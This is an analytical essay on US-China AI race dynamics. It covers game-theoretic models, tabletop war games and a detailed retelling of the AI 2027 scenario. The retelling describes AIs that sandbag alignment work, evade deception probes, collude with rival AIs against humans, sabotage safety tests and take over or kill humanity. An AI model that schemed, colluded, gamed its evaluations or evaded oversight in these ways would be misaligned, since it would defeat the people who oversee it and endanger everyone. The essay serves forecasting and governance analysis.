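The leader can maintain a safety level s of at most D/e, where D is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams, or full safety if D is at least e. This matches the paper's result. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, maximum safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.2, maximum safety rises to 0.5, although neither team's technology has changed.

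A series of small cuts in safety can take the teams that low. If the leader starts at full safety, the rival can win with safety just under 0.9, which is worth much more to it than the 0.5 it would get if the leader won. The leader then cuts its safety slightly to get back in front, and the rival cuts again. They stop when the leader's safety is 0.2 and the rival's is 0.1, because winning and losing are then worth the same to the rival.

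The leader would have done better to concede. If it had stayed at full safety and let the rival win at a safety level of 0.9, the result would have been worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to it, rather than 0.2. It keeps cutting safety because, at each step, winning at slightly higher risk looks better than losing. A scenario in which the leader can commit itself in advance could therefore end quite differently.

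To use the formula, a writer has to convert months into the model's units. If full precautions take 12 months longer than none, a three-month lead is D = 0.25. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can then maintain safety of 0.5, and would need a six-month lead for full safety. This assumes that every month of precautions adds the same amount of safety. If the first few months add most of it, a short lead allows more safety than the formula implies.

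### Why knowing more can make things worse

The paper also compares what happens when teams know different amounts about each other. It draws each team's ability at random from between 0 and µ, so a high µ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
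| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's strength, including its own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks, whereas a team that knows nothing has to weigh a small gain in its chance of winning against a certain loss of safety. But sharing information can be safer than each team knowing only its own strength. With two teams and both µ and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if both teams know each other's strength as well as their own, and 78% if each knows only its own.

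More teams usually increase the danger as well, except when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case, a large group probably includes at least one team strong enough to win without taking risks.

American and Chinese developers publish test results and both countries spy on each other, so the US–China contest is closer to full information than to ignorance. Companies that keep their best models in-house reduce what rivals know. In this model, such secrecy could make the race safer, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that it also makes trust harder to build.

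In this model, one team always builds the AI. Two governments might both prefer that nobody build it, but whether they could act on that preference depends on how the game is structured.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. An agreement to hold back is therefore unstable. Katzke and Futerman see the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do. It is then stable for both sides to hold back, but also for both to race.

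The two games can differ in a single payoff. The middle column below uses the payoffs from Katzke and Futerman, whose table makes sense only if the column player's payoff is listed first. The last column is the same except for one payoff.

| Outcome for one country | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

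Whether rivals race depends largely on whether a country does better by racing while the other holds back than by both holding back. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why it would do worse. First, the rival might attack before the country's AI project succeeded. Secrecy would not solve this, because leaks would let the rival keep up, and a project that didn't leak would give the rival more reason to strike. Second, the country might lose control of its own system, because a decisive advantage requires rapid progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Third, whoever ran the system would have so much power at home that American democracy might not survive.

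The risk of attack is the strongest of these reasons, since a rival with no project of its own would still have cause for fear. The argument about control is weaker because a country with no competitor could slow down near the end, which should make racing alone less dangerous than racing against someone. Concentrated power is bad for citizens, but the officials who decide whether to race might be the ones who gain it. A government that put dominance ahead of survival would also value racing alone more highly, which could turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

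Even in a trust dilemma, governments may not trust each other enough to hold back. With the payoffs above, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still work. But the one-in-nine threshold depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If mutual restraint were valued at 3, the country would need to see more than an even chance that the other will hold back.

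Another example in the same paper implies that much more trust is necessary. Washington believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. Washington therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would do the same. Loss of control is the only danger of building in this example, whereas the payoff table also has to cover war and upheaval at home. A scenario writer who wants restraint to come easily needs Washington and Beijing to take those other dangers seriously.

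### What turns one game into the other

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, get both games from one model. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A cautious country facing one that accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost c. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

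(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival stays cautious. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, this gain is 1.6, and mutual caution becomes stable once the shared loss exceeds it. Easy copying would make caution easier to sustain, because it narrows the gap between first and second place. But if one country expects the other to accelerate, it should accelerate too, however large the loss, since in this model both will suffer it anyway.

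Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance of AGI arriving in each round. Each country can then punish the other for accelerating by accelerating in turn. This threat deters acceleration if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries do better in the meantime by being cautious than by racing. If AGI may well arrive in the next round, the punishment may come too late. This suggests that two countries could keep an agreement more easily several years before takeoff than a few months before it.

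In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes something close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which breaking out of any treaty would be too tempting. A LessWrong post from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, replies with a calculation. It assigns a value of 0 to nobody building superintelligence, 1 to winning safely, −1 to losing to a rival and −9 to loss of control. If q is the chance of losing control, racing alone is worth (1 − q) − 9q, which is negative when q is above 10%. Above that level the race is a trust dilemma. The threshold falls to 1% if loss of control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and rises to 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good.

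The calculation is correct, but a trust dilemma at q = 10% would be of little use to negotiators. With the same payoffs and an equal chance of winning, a country should pause only if it is more than (1 − q)/(9q) confident that the other will pause. That threshold is 100% when q is 10%, 44% when q is 20% and 11% when q is 50%.

The post also points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose. But fear of losing can still prevent a deal. If losing to the rival is worth −3 rather than −1, the confidence needed for a deal at q = 20% rises from 44% to 62%.

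A commenter on the post questions the value it puts on winning. A leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. That would raise the threshold, at least for leaders who thought they could control the system.

In the first game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring both more growth. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first worsen this outcome. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

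### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a catastrophe would have to look before two self-interested states stopped racing. Each state either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries no such risk but slows it down. In the harshest version of the model, winning is worth 1, losing 0 and catastrophe −C. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival, but here it can be far worse.

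The paper's appendix gives a formula for the value of C at which each state would stop racing. The table applies this formula to a level race and to a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by racing while the other pauses. Luck also affects who wins, and the paper's "uncertainty" setting is 0.1.

| State | Pauses if the other pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if the other races, when C is above |
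|---|---|---|
| Either side in a level race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, 0.2 ahead | 0 (always) | 1.4 |
| Follower, 0.2 behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In a level race, both states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If one state has a lead of 0.2 and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The follower's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

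A lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If both governments put C at 2 or 3, a mutual pause can hold when the race is even but not when one side is well ahead. If they put it at 5, a lead helps, because the leader would pause whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response is to pause too. Anthropic's view that safety talks go best when the US has a long lead fits this model only if both governments regard catastrophe as much worse than losing.

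These thresholds depend on some rough inputs. The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of researchers, whose median forecasts for extinction are often nearer 5%. At 5%, the threshold for a mutual pause in a level race rises from 1.6 to 2.9. It falls to 0.8 if the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning. If pausing still left a 5% risk, the threshold would be 2.0. None of these changes rules out a pause, but each would matter to a government close to the threshold.

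A bigger problem is that under the model's moratorium, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so without risk. The model therefore compares a careless race with a perfectly safe one. This may fit a temporary halt that solves the safety problem, but it poorly describes an open-ended ban under which nobody builds superintelligence or gets its benefits.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the threshold. They point to warnings from leading scientists, polls of the American public and the network of government AI safety institutes that followed Britain's 2023 summit. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause. Much of their evidence comes from the United States and its allies, but the model also depends on Beijing being worried.

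Public concern had also not persuaded the White House by 2025. Dean Ball, who had just left a White House post, said in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* that most people in the administration considered an intelligence explosion unlikely. The US and Chinese leaders have since agreed to talk about AI risks, which is much easier than giving up a chance to win.

### When people play the race

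All these models assume that the players know the payoffs and calculate correctly, but tabletop games do not. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising. Three of the researchers ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical session had 8 to 12 players, usually in four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country.

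All teams choose their moves at the same time, without knowing the others' choices. Each turn, they divide their research effort among the branches of a "technology tree" and take up to two other actions of any kind, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, which they can keep secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The game usually builds towards "radically transformative AI", which is comparable to AGI. A final roll then helps determine whether the system is safe, with better odds for teams that have invested in safety.

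The players included university students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone with expert knowledge of AI or its governance.

The study mostly gives frequencies in words rather than counts:

| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
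| At least one team championed AI safety | Almost every game |
| A team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns | Never |
| Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly | A few games |
| Somebody broke such an agreement | Usually |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader | "Quite a few" games |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
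| Somebody used nuclear weapons | A few games |

No team held back its most advanced system, even though many players worried about AI risk and the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game. Some teams did pause before anyone reached AGI, and those games often ended better. Fighting never improved an ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to rush.

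The players may have failed to delay because race pressure overrides people's principles, or because they knew the game was nearly over. In theory, players in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round will not cooperate in that round, because nobody can punish them afterwards, and this can undo cooperation in earlier rounds too. A real government would have to live with the results and would seldom know which round was the last. But if the first superintelligence did settle everything, its arrival would also be a last round.

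Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Teams that had spent the whole game building a lead could lose it on the final turn because they had neglected security. The two-player models leave out theft, although it can change the size of the lead just when both sides are deciding whether to race.

Players representing China's government were at least as careful about safety as those representing the US government, and they controlled their companies more easily. This is better evidence about the players than about the Chinese government, because nearly all the in-person sessions took place in Europe or the United States and none took place in China. The facilitators also noticed that many players were less comfortable playing Chinese roles.

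### A game that ended in extinction

TIME watched a game session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team stopped all chip exports to China, and the moderator, Gruetzemacher, responded by raising the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. No team put resources into safety that turn. When the game reached 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

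The players chose the chip embargo and the risky deployment. The moderator and the rules supplied the nanotechnology and the link between the embargo and an invasion. TIME notes that the game's designers expect very powerful AI within a few years, expect it to be dangerous, and built both beliefs into the rules. Gruetzemacher hoped the players would leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong.

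Governments run similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began one in 2022 to prepare for AGI. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

### Why the outcomes are not frequencies

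Intelligence Rising can't be used to estimate the true rate of delay in the way that independent trials could, where no delays in 40 trials would mean the rate is probably below about 7%. The players were not a random sample of people who might one day make such decisions, and the facilitators compared notes between sessions, so their later rulings drew on earlier games. The dice and the scoring also reflect the designers' guesses. If a rule gives an attack a one-in-three chance of success, about a third of attacks in the game will succeed, whatever would happen in a real war.

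Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote up the results. They relied partly on memory, and had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously. They also note that no start-ups are among the game's main players, although small companies were building some of the best models.

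Katzke and Futerman cite an earlier version of the study as evidence that a country falling behind might strike first. This evidence is weak because the game rewards whoever reaches the most advanced AI, and many players already believed that such AI would be decisive. The sessions do show that informed people with this belief can talk themselves into an attack, which is useful to know if real officials come to share it.

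Games can still reveal where a plan depends on someone else's cooperation. An embargo that looks like a safe way to protect a lead may look less safe once someone plays the rival. A scenario writer can use the rival's response from a single session, since it only has to be plausible.

Games could also test causes better than they have so far. Several groups could play under the usual rules, while similar groups play a version where second place is nearly as good as first. If runners-up attack about as often in both versions, the prize for coming first probably does not drive the attacks.

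## Writing the baseline: a narrow American lead

A baseline is the version of a scenario that a writer works out first and then varies. The most influential baseline, from *AI 2027*, puts the United States a few months ahead of China. Its writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and worked forward one period at a time. They finished the ending in which the race continues before writing a more hopeful one from the same starting point.

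### From six months behind to two

In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary has always distrusted software companies, but he now orders a national effort. DeepCent can soon use almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

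Pooling chips is not enough, because China's weaker models slow its research. Its intelligence services think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk being locked out. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. They use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the model from each of 25 servers in less than two hours.

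The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but the Tianwan site has cut its outside connections and suffers little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August, OpenBrain has a research multiplier of 25 and DeepCent has 10, a level OpenBrain reached in June. DeepCent is therefore two months behind. It has half of OpenBrain's compute and has just lost its last spy. Chinese diplomats ask about an arms-control treaty but make no progress. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

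### The vote

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Adding random noise to a model normally makes it worse, but Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do them badly. The researchers' probes, which look for particular kinds of thought in a model's internal activity, also keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover while Agent-4 is doing unrelated work.

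This evidence is not proof, because the probes often give false alarms. In other experiments, the safety team has deliberately built misaligned models and found that OpenBrain's methods cannot reliably detect or correct them. So Agent-4 could be hiding its goals, but the team can't confirm this from the experiments.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. After a whistleblower tells the press in October, the decision falls to the joint committee of company and government representatives. Opponents of a pause call the evidence inconclusive and point out that Agent-3 monitors Agent-4's work. They add that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a slowdown would give up the lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both unlikely. In the race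 ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

A rough calculation shows why the short lead matters. Suppose a committee member considers Chinese dominance and an AI takeover equally bad. The member should vote to pause if Agent-4 is more likely to take over than a pause is to result in Chinese dominance. With a two-month lead, a long investigation might look like a 50% risk of Chinese dominance, so even a member who sees a 30% risk of takeover would vote to continue. If the lead were long enough that a pause added only a 5% risk, the same 30% takeover risk would justify stopping. Opponents of a pause also have an advantage because anyone can count the weeks it would lose, while the danger from Agent-4 depends on disputed tests.

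The committee gives too little weight to how likely DeepCent is to have the same problem. DeepCent builds on the stolen Agent-2 and other American secrets, so whatever went wrong with Agent-4 could easily go wrong in China. A Chinese victory might then leave a misaligned Chinese AI in control of the world rather than Beijing. That weakens the case for racing and strengthens the case for asking Beijing to stop too. China has joined international summits that same month that demand a pause. American officials have some reason to be wary, since a country losing the race would want a pause whether or not it cared about safety.

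The story may also be optimistic in assuming there would be any warning. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4, because it is already somewhat better than people at AI research.

### If the race continues

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. By November, DeepCent is three months behind, and Chinese researchers have frightened the General Secretary with their arguments about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the President agrees.

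The lead was too short to risk a pause in October, but in November it is a reason to press on and win. If decision-makers accept both arguments, they will not see a lead of any length as a reason to stop.

The AIs then use the rivalry to argue for more power. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Each government gives its AI a larger role in the armed forces and creates special economic zones where robots build factories that make more robots. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month. Neither government can easily withdraw its AI, because the other would keep using its own.

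DeepCent's newer model, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs have different goals but agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029, they propose to end the arms race by replacing themselves with one system, Consensus-1, which will supposedly care about both countries. International monitors watch America replace its old AI. Consensus-1 actually serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

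The writers are less sure about the killing than about the loss of control. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, since keeping them alive would take few of its resources. In the story, people probably lose their last chance to regain control in December 2027, more than two years before the attack.

### If OpenBrain slows down

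In the *AI 2027* slowdown ending, the committee stops copies of Agent-4 from communicating through their shared memory and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. When they question isolated copies about Agent-4's past work, the copies tell contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts the model down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English so that people can follow its thinking. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

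The United States regains its lead by pooling compute. The President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then has five times DeepCent's compute. By February 2028, OpenBrain's research multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them slow DeepCent by a further 40%.

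China fears it will never catch up. It seeks a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one, but neither government trusts inspections to catch the other cheating. DeepCent also suspects that its own model is misaligned. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so the Party settles for an alignment method that is supposed to be quick and hopes it works.

OpenBrain has an aligned model, Safer-2, by January, about three months after the vote. The President then chooses to race again rather than make a deal, so the "slowdown" is brief. When superintelligence arrives in April, some of OpenBrain's researchers beg for more time to check it, but DeepCent is too close behind to allow a delay.

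In June, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer China a set of tests. The Chinese use older models to build and run the tests, and the results look fine. But DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged them, since it has effectively been running security at China's data centres.

A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China to Safer-4, the American superintelligence. Under the deal, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space, DeepCent-2 gets the rest, and the United States can do roughly what it wants with China. A public peace treaty disguises the deal, and another Consensus-1 enforces both agreements on chips that can run nothing else. This time the White House knows about the deal, because Safer-4 reports everything. Around 2030, the AIs help overthrow the Communist Party.

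This ending depends on solving alignment in about three months. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a good ending in which alignment took longer, but could not make the geopolitics realistic. Kokotajlo, the lead author, said in a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that solving alignment would obviously take more than three months and probably more than a year. If he is right, the hopeful ending probably fails in early 2028, when OpenBrain goes back to full speed with a model it has not made safe.

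### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how much the United States would lose by pausing for three months in October 2027, depending on how far behind China is. It assumes that DeepCent would then advance as fast as OpenBrain did.

| DeepCent's lag | DeepCent's research multiplier | After a three-month American pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | About 50 | China leads by 2 months |
| 2 months (the story) | About 25 | China leads by 1 month |
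| 6 months | Between 4 and 10 | The United States leads by 3 months |
| 13–14 months | Between 1.5 and 2 | The United States leads by 10–11 months |
| 18 months | About 1.5 | The United States leads by 15 months |

The assumption about speed favours China, because DeepCent has only half of OpenBrain's compute. If DeepCent worked at half the speed, it would take four months to make up a two-month lag, and OpenBrain would still be slightly ahead after a three-month pause. The committee might therefore have been able to investigate without OpenBrain losing its lead.

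With a one-month lead, the United States almost certainly couldn't pause long enough to learn much without letting China overtake it with an AI as advanced as Agent-4, and possibly as dangerous. But with the race that close, neither government could be confident of winning, so both would have more reason to want a joint pause.

An eighteen-month lead would allow a year of safety work with six months to spare. The government would still have to make OpenBrain's American rivals stop too, and leaders would have to want the pause. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that most of the people they have spoken to at frontier AI companies don't expect to need a slowdown at all. Leaders who refused to pause with a three-month lead might also refuse with eighteen months.

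The committee's dilemma depends heavily on one successful theft. If the theft fails, DeepCent, which was six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, has to rely on its own models. It would still be six months behind at the vote if it kept pace with OpenBrain after mid-2026, and more than a year behind if it worked at half the speed. A successful theft still looks plausible, since the AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached even the level of security that OpenBrain has in mid-2026, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

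China already sees warning signs in both endings, but they make little difference, because Washington thinks it is winning when the General Secretary is frightened, and Beijing suspects a trick when Washington offers evidence. A writer who wanted to change the outcome would need both governments to become worried at about the same time, through tests that each could repeat on its own models. Those tests would have to come before the AIs took charge of security, a job Agent-4 already has by September 2027.

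### War, a deal or surrender

AI 2027 assumes that the leader gains a decisive advantage, and concludes from this that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. Rivals will foresee that advantage and push for an agreement, and if they don't get one, they may go to war rather than submit.

Those are the main choices for a trailing government that is sure its rival will soon be able to dominate it. If neither country gains a decisive advantage, the two could instead live with each other's AIs without a treaty, much as nuclear powers live with each other's missiles. The leader could also stall, perhaps because its own public turned against AI, or the follower could overtake it. Counting all these cases as effective surrender, because the follower neither fought nor signed anything, would make the list complete, but readers couldn't tell from it who ended up with power.

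The claim also leaves out whether the governments still control their AIs. Both endings of AI 2027 include a signed treaty, so both look like deals. In the race ending, the AIs make the actual deal with each other, and both governments have in effect surrendered to them. In the slowdown ending, China signs what it believes is a compromise, but its AI has already surrendered on China's behalf. A scenario should therefore track relations between the governments separately from each government's control over its own AI.

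### What the writers have changed since

In April 2025, the writers thought 2027, the year in the title, was roughly the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland's median for AI that could do all of a top programmer's work was 2030.

The forecasts lengthened later that year and have since shortened. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again shortened the forecasts slightly and estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. By July, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, a little over a year later than in the scenario. The group now says its forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

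A delay of about a year would not change the contest much by itself, since China can't build enough advanced chip factories in that time. The AI Futures Project says that the story's starting point for mid-2026 was about right, since the actual American lead is around seven months and 12% is still a reasonable guess for China's share of compute. The story's larger error is about Chinese politics, because China has apparently not merged its AI projects or given them the priority that the story describes. A model stolen today would therefore go to a company with far fewer chips than the story's DeepCent, and the American lead would probably recover faster than it does in the story.

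Lifland also expects a closer race among American companies than the story shows. He told AXRP that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, and that by the time the race tightened, changing the plot would have meant rewriting everything that followed. He thinks a close race could make companies trust each other less, but would also make it harder for one of them to seize power.

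Kokotajlo now argues that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, rather than wait for a deal like the one in *AI 2040*. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he reasons that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress also slows China's. This contradicts the main argument for racing in *AI 2027*, that a pause by one side would give the other the lead. His reasoning would be less persuasive at the story's branch point, because by then DeepCent has a stolen model that speeds up its own research, and its spies are gone. An American slowdown would slow China more before a theft, while Chinese companies still depend on copying what American companies release.

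## Changing the lead: wide, level or Chinese

A writer whose baseline has a narrow American lead can create a branch by widening the lead, removing it or giving it to China. Everything else should stay the same, including the date takeoff starts, the difficulty of alignment and the people in office, so that any difference in the ending comes from the lead.

Changing only the lead is hard, because most things that would change it also change something else. Tighter chip rules slow Chinese companies but also give Beijing more reason to fear American dominance. A takeoff that starts five years later gives China time to build chip factories but also gives researchers everywhere five more years to work on alignment. If the scenario with the later takeoff ends well, readers can't tell whether the change in the lead or the extra time for alignment research was responsible.

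### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

In Anthropic's hopeful scenario, American models are 12–24 months ahead of China's in 2028, and the lead is growing. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies.

In the gloomy scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has adopted AI in its economy and armed forces so effectively that it gets more out of slightly weaker models. Its hackers have gained further access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world on older Chinese chips. They can spare these chips because customers in China use American ones that Chinese companies have bought under licence, smuggled or rented.

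Anthropic attributes the difference to three policies. The United States would close the loopholes for smuggled chips, rented chips and chipmaking equipment. It would punish distillation and help American companies detect it, and it would promote exports of American AI. Anthropic adds that the chip rules would also hinder distillation, because a company needs a minimum amount of compute to do it well.

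The paper does not show how these policies would add up to a lead of 12–24 months, but a calculation shows how much they would have to slow China down. Suppose China was seven months behind when the paper appeared in May 2026. To match an American model from June 2028, it must cover 32 months of American progress, the seven it was behind plus the 25 from May 2026 to June 2028. If the lead is 12 months, China matches that model in June 2029, 37 months after the paper appeared, so its average speed is 32/37, or 86%, of America's.

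| American lead in June 2028 | China's average speed compared with America's |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 65% |
| 12 months | 86% |
| 7 months | 100% |
| 3 months | 114% |
| None | 128% |

The gloomy scenario is therefore close to what would happen if nothing changed. Anthropic's introduction describes Chinese companies catching up with and even overtaking America, but in the scenario itself they remain slightly behind. To overtake by mid-2028, they would need to advance more than 28% faster than the Americans for two years. A writer who wants China to overtake needs a stronger cause than loopholes that already exist.

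The hopeful scenario looks easier to reach. By the earlier rule of thumb that research speed rises with compute to the power of 0.53, China would work at 65% of America's speed if its leading project had slightly less than half as much compute as America's. The compute gap between leading companies was probably already larger than that, yet China's lag had not grown, presumably because its companies were copying. The wide lead therefore depends at least as much on stopping the copying as on chips. Distillation is only one way to copy, so blocking it might not be enough.

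Washington has since tightened some chip controls and loosened others. The House voted 369–22 in January to restrict remote access to advanced chips, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper. The administration's November rule now imposes many of the same restrictions. But the administration has also approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips to Chinese buyers, a policy from the gloomy scenario. Anthropic would benefit from both export promotion and restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

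### Separating the lead from its use

Anthropic's two scenarios differ in two ways at once. In one, America is far ahead and its AI has spread around the world, while in the other China is close behind and uses AI better. Anthropic accepts that quick adoption could outweigh weaker models, but neither scenario explores what would happen if America were 18 months ahead and China still put AI to use faster.

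OpenAI's set of four scenarios separates the two more cleanly. Sam Brannen of its Intelligence and Investigations team wrote *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, an issue of the company's newsletter, OpenAI's *The Prompt* (2025), which looks about two years ahead. It varies computing capacity and the adoption of AI. DataFunTalk, in *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, describes how the original diagram combines the two, giving four scenarios:

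| | American AI spreads more widely | Chinese AI gains ground |
|---|---|---|
| **American compute grows strongly** | America's AI Century | China's AI+ World |
| **American compute falters** | The US Standard | Global AI with Chinese Characteristics |

The top row shows the effect of adoption alone. The United States keeps adding compute in both scenarios, but in China's AI+ World a growing number of countries choose Chinese AI because it is cheap and easy to adapt. The causes are harder to separate in the bottom-right scenario, where China benefits from relief from export controls, technical breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown all at once. A writer who borrowed that scenario would want to know whether China could still lead with only one or two of the three.

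OpenAI's scenarios do not specify a lead in months and, like Anthropic's, do not include a loss of control over AI. They also come from a company that sells AI and wants more data centres, and Brannen concludes that the United States has a clear path to lasting leadership.

### What a wide lead does for survival

Anthropic's hopeful scenario is more reassuring about who rules than about whether people survive. A lead reduces the risk of extinction only if the leader uses some of the extra time for safety work. A company that is 18 months ahead but spends one month checking its models reduces the risk less than a company that is four months ahead and spends two months checking.

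In Anthropic's scenario the American lead is still growing, so American developers have not slowed to China's pace. They may be doing a lot of safety work and still be moving faster than China, but the paper doesn't describe any pause or delay. It says the lead gives democracies time to set rules and norms. The scenario needs a further step in which somebody uses that time to make a dangerous model safe.

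In the hopeful scenario, several American laboratories share the country's lead, so only the government could make them all pause for long. A wide lead would let it do so without much fear of China, but officials might then see no urgent need to regulate.

### Is a tie more dangerous?

The main argument that a tie is the most dangerous case is that either country would lose first place by pausing for a few weeks. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals with no lead between them take no precautions.

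A tie also means two projects have to keep control of their AIs. If each had an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail would be 36%. That figure is probably too high for projects that copy each other, because they would tend to share the same flaws. A wide lead might let an aligned leader contain a misaligned follower. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, China's superintelligence is misaligned but less capable than America's, and it has to settle for a bargain.

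Anthropic also warns about misuse. Chinese companies often publish the weights of their models, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. If those models are nearly as good as the best in the world, terrorists could use them without safeguards.

The opposite view is that parity makes agreement easier. The African Futures and Innovation programme's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* compares AI with nuclear weapons, which have been used only when a single country had them. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate, neither superpower used them, and the two later negotiated a system of treaties and inspections. The programme considers parity a likely precondition for similar progress on AI. A government that expects to win has little reason to accept limits, and one that expects to lose may suspect that the limits will make its position permanent.

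In 1962, when the superpowers came close to war over Cuba, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. It was still cautious, because even a few Soviet warheads could have destroyed American cities. This suggests that a weaker country may not need equality to be taken seriously, as long as it can do great harm.

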